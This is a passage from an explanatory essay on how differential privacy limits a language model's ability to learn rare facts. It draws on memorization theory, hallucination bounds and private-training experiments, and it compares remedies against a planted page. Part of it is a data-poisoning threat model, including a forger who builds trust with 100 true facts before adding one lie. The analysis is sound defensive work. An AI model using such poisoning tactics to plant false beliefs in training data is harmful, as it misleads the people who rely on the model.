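In one of Feldman's calculations, 50,000 examples come from 50,000 subpopulations. The second most common subpopulation is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17 percent of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation, and a learner that doesn't fit them loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy. Differential privacy lowers accuracy more for smaller groups. With ten possible labels and 5,000 subpopulations, an $\epsilon$ of about 1.8 lowers it by at least 1.5 percentage points for a group with 50,000 examples and at least 3.5 for one with 10,000. A model would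 probably also lose more accuracy on the history of a region that few people write about.

Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory on real photos in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They trained 2,000 networks on random 70 percent samples of ImageNet, then compared the networks that had trained on a given photo with those that had not. For about 32 percent of the photos, training on the photo raised the chance of labeling it correctly by at least 30 percentage points. Removing these memorized photos lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of random photos.

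That difference is small, partly because the memorized photos include mislabeled ones and outliers that don't help the model classify other photos. The better evidence is that 1,298 test photos, or 2.6 percent of the test set, each depended substantially on a single training photo. Some of these pairs were near-duplicates or came from the same shoot, but most were different pictures that looked alike. On CIFAR-100, a smaller collection, removing the influential training photos lowered accuracy on the test photos that depended on them from 72 to 45 percent and hardly changed accuracy on the rest.

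These numbers don't carry over directly to language models. A classifier that memorizes one photo of a rare bird can recognize other photos of it, whereas a language model that memorizes the year a mill opened can use that fact only for questions about that mill. The classifier also has to choose a label, so it is likely to get wrong anything it fails to memorize, while a language model can decline to answer.

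There are still good reasons to expect a similar effect. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of research on memorization, note that Feldman's definition also works for generative models if the measure of performance doesn't need labels. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, argue that a language model is a classifier too, with the next token as its label. Contexts with similar meanings form clusters, and many clusters have only a few examples in the training data. Different wordings of the question about the mill would form one such cluster.

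They also prove that, for simple kinds of cluster, an accurate learner needs to store less incidental detail as it sees more examples. With a single example, the learner can't tell which details are typical, so it has to keep many of them. In one case the amount it must store falls in proportion to the number of examples, and in another each further example cuts it to about a quarter. This gives developers some hope of reducing memorization of names and phrasing on well-covered subjects. But the learner still has to store the mill's year, no matter how many pages state it.

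### Facts seen once and invented answers

A model that hasn't learned a fact may make one up. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that some of this is unavoidable for a calibrated model, meaning one whose probabilities match how often things occur. They assume that the training data contains no errors and that the facts are arbitrary, as birthdays are. A calibrated model must assign some probability to true statements missing from the data. The data doesn't distinguish these from false statements, which are far more numerous, so most of that probability goes to falsehoods.

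We can estimate how many facts are missing from the data by counting those that appear only once. If we remove a random mention of a birthday, the chance that no other mention of that birthday remains is the share of mentions that are the only one for their birthday. A new mention is in almost the same position as the removed one, so this share estimates how often new text will mention a birthday that the data lacks. The method goes back to Alan Turing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* predicts that if 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model will get at least 20 percent of them wrong. The paper's theorem also covers models that answer questions and can say "I don't know".

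The theorem covers only errors about facts missing from the data. A model can avoid errors about facts that appear once by memorizing them, but a strict limit on influence prevents this. Suppose 20 percent of birthday mentions are of birthdays mentioned only once, and another 12 percent are of birthdays mentioned exactly twice. By the same reasoning, about 20 percent of new mentions will be of birthdays missing from the data, and about 12 percent will be of birthdays that appear in it once. A calibrated model that can learn nothing from one document has to guess at both kinds, so its error rate rises from about 20 to about 32 percent.

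This reasoning works best when there are many plausible wrong answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* includes a correction for the number of wrong answers. The correction is about 1 percentage point for the mill's 200 possible years, but on a yes-or-no question it is so large that the bound gives no information. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one version of the original bound also gives no information when the training set is too large relative to the number of unseen statements.

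A model can hallucinate less by giving up calibration. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns deliberately made models overconfident about facts they had learned well, which left less probability for invented ones. Ramesh and colleagues report that this reduced hallucinations by up to 40 percent. Privacy noise also upsets calibration, but in a way that increases hallucination. When Ramesh and colleagues added such noise to a toy model of who ate what and where, false statements became steadily more common because the noise gave probability to combinations that never occurred in the data.

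### What the definition forces and what training adds

The 3.7 percent limit for the mill follows from the definition of differential privacy alone. In *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) construct a method that reaches this limit, which proves that it can't be lowered without a stronger guarantee. For the mill, the method would output a single year. If the page is in the data, it would choose the page's year with probability 3.2 percent and otherwise draw one of the 200 years at random. Without the page, it would always draw at random. The page's year would come up 3.7 percent of the time with the page and 0.5 percent without it, a ratio of exactly $e^2$.

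VaultGemma's training seems to let one sequence raise the average belief from 0.5 percent to only about 0.6 percent, as estimated from its published settings. A better training method might recover some of the difference between 0.6 and 3.7 percent.

Raising the belief further requires a weaker guarantee. For one page to raise it to 50 percent, $\epsilon$ must be at least 4.6, which would also let one planted page move a yes-or-no belief from 50 to 99.5 percent.

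Ramesh and colleagues found a much larger gap between what the definition permits and what a model learns. They trained GPT-2, a small model, on invented facts, such as the capital of a country called Zephyria. Training made 15 passes through the data, and each fact appeared between 1 and 60 times per pass. They counted facts as learned if the model gave the right answers an average probability of at least 50 percent.

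A pretrained GPT-2 trained without differential privacy learned facts that appeared once per epoch. At $\epsilon = 30$, a fact had to appear 60 times per epoch, or 900 times in total, and at $\epsilon = 13$ or below the model learned none, even at that frequency. At $\epsilon = 1{,}311$, which guarantees practically no privacy, a fact still had to appear either 7 or 30 times per epoch (the paper gives both figures). A GPT-2 that started from random weights needed 30 appearances per epoch at that setting and learned no facts at stricter ones.

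The definition doesn't require failure on this scale. The experiment used 30 invented answers, and at its strictest setting, an $\epsilon$ of 6.4, the definition would let a single appearance raise the model's belief in the right answer from 1 in 30 to over 99 percent. The training method caused the failure, and it was tested under unusually unfavorable conditions. Batches averaged only 64 records, so at this setting the noise per record was about 13,000 times as large as in VaultGemma's training. The experiment is good evidence that private training on a small data set can lose facts entirely, but it doesn't show how many repetitions a large private model needs.

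For a more realistic test, Ramesh and colleagues had models write encyclopedia articles, then used a program to split each article into separate claims and check them against the real Wikipedia page. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on Wikipedia articles created after its pretraining data ended, and also tested models that already had such articles in their pretraining data. The figures are the average percentage of claims that the program judged correct:

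| Model | AI topics | Science topics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J before fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| GPT-J, ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| GPT-J, $\epsilon = 16$ | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| GPT-J, $\epsilon = 8$ | 31.6 | 53.5 |
| VaultGemma, pretrained at $\epsilon = 2$ | 43.2 | 39.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B, the same data mixture without privacy | 49.4 | 50.3 |

Private fine-tuning at $\epsilon = 8$ produced no measurable gain on AI topics, which were mostly new to GPT-J. VaultGemma did worse than Gemma 2 2B on both sets of topics. Size alone probably doesn't explain this, because Gemma 3 1B, which is about as large as VaultGemma, scored around 50 percent on both.

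The program's judgments agreed only modestly with human annotators' judgments, but the annotators also found more unsupported claims after private training. Among the better articles on AI topics, the real page supported 54 percent of the ordinary model's claims and 32 percent of those from the model trained at $\epsilon = 16$.

The private models tended to invent facts rather than leave them out. When prompted with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that designs algorithms, GPT-J described a video game after private fine-tuning at either setting. After ordinary fine-tuning, it described a tool for generating molecular structures, which was also wrong.

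Private fine-tuning also flattened the models' predictions by spreading probability over more tokens. This did little harm on subjects from GPT-J's original training data, because the most likely tokens mostly stayed the most likely. The ranking changed more on new subjects, and accuracy fell. This is consistent with noise shifting probability toward wrong answers, though it doesn't prove that flattening caused the errors.

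### Telling the two mill pages apart

Developers can't tell the two pages apart from their text alone, but they can add information from other sources, leave the decision to someone else, or give up some knowledge or protection.

| Remedy | What separates the honest page from the planted one | What happens to the honest page's year |
|---|---|---|
| Judging sources | The publisher's record and motives | The model can learn it |
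| Requiring confirmation | A second, independent source | The model ignores it until another source appears |
| Leaving rare facts to retrieval | The reader's knowledge of the website | The model repeats it and names the source |
| Exempting trusted data | A list of trusted collections | The model can learn it if the page is on the list |
| Abstaining | Nothing | The model says that it doesn't know |
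| Guarding chosen outputs | A list of outputs to prevent | The model can learn it, and the planted year too |

Judging sources comes closest to what a Bayesian reader does. But a developer can measure a publisher's error rate only on claims that other sources also cover. A forger could copy 100 true, well-documented facts onto a website and then add one lie. Finding no errors in those 100 facts suggests an error rate below about 3 percent, so a reader who assumes any errors are random would believe the lie with about 97 percent confidence. Small, honest websites, on the other hand, may have too few checkable claims to earn any trust.

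Requiring a second source to confirm each fact means that a source doesn't need a reputation, but it excludes facts that have only one source. A developer could look for the missing confirmation, for instance by asking someone to consult the parish records. At ten minutes per fact, checking a million facts would take one person about 80 years of full-time work. Checking only the facts that users ask about would be more practical. The checker also has to establish that the second source is independent of the first.

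If a model retrieves rare facts instead of learning them in training, a developer can strictly limit every document's effect on training, and the model can still answer the question about the mill. Kalai and Vempala's analysis gives this some support, suggesting that consulting a database of facts while answering can reduce hallucination, even if the database contains only facts from the training data. A developer can also correct or withdraw a retrieved page without retraining the model, and a reader who sees the page's address may recognize it as a county archive or a reporter's joke website.

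But the proof about removals also applies to retrieved pages, so an answer that depends on one page can't be certified to survive that page's removal. The planted page is just as easy to retrieve, and many readers won't check where an answer came from. Retrieval under differential privacy might limit the damage, but Ramesh and colleagues didn't test it, and they note that privacy is hard to maintain over many queries.

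A developer can exempt trusted data and still have strong guarantees against everything else. The developer could first train privately on the web and then normally on a county archive, keeping the guarantee for web pages. The developer could also repeat or paraphrase the archive's records until the model learns them. Voting allows a similar exemption. If all 20 models train on the archive as well as on their own shards, they may all learn the mill's year, and adding or removing nine web pages can't change the outcome of a unanimous vote.

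This protection doesn't stop a forged or mistaken archive record from influencing all 20 models. It also favors institutions that developers already know, but the only page about a mill may well belong to a local enthusiast. Feldman suggests a more gradual approach, giving the groups that lose the most accuracy a weaker privacy guarantee if the benefit justifies the risk. A developer could do the same for moderately trusted sources, but would still have to decide which sources qualify.

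Abstaining keeps the model from inventing a substitute for the honest page's fact, though it doesn't recover the fact. To encourage abstaining, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes telling models how confident they should be to answer. With a threshold of 90 percent, a right answer scores one point, a wrong one loses nine and "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing raises the expected score only above 90 percent confidence. Under ordinary marking, a model that gives the mill's true year a probability of 3.7 percent still does better by guessing. Nine of the ten well-known tests the paper examined give no credit for abstaining.

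It isn't clear how well abstention would work in a privately trained model. Ramesh and colleagues did not train their models to abstain, but they expect that doing so would reduce hallucinations without eliminating them. Even a model that abstained perfectly couldn't answer questions about rare facts it hadn't learned.

Guarding only chosen outputs gives up less knowledge. For example, a validity certificate can cover advice to mix bleach with ammonia, while a single page can still teach the model about a mill. The proof about removals doesn't rule this out, because the answer about the mill has no certificate. For the same reason, the model has no protection against the planted year unless someone already knows that it is false and adds it to the list of guarded outputs.

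Such a guard can also block a true correction. Suppose no single document can change the maximum dose a model gives for a drug. If the manufacturer discovers a danger and publishes one notice halving that maximum, the model will keep giving the old one until more documents repeat the warning or someone changes the guard.
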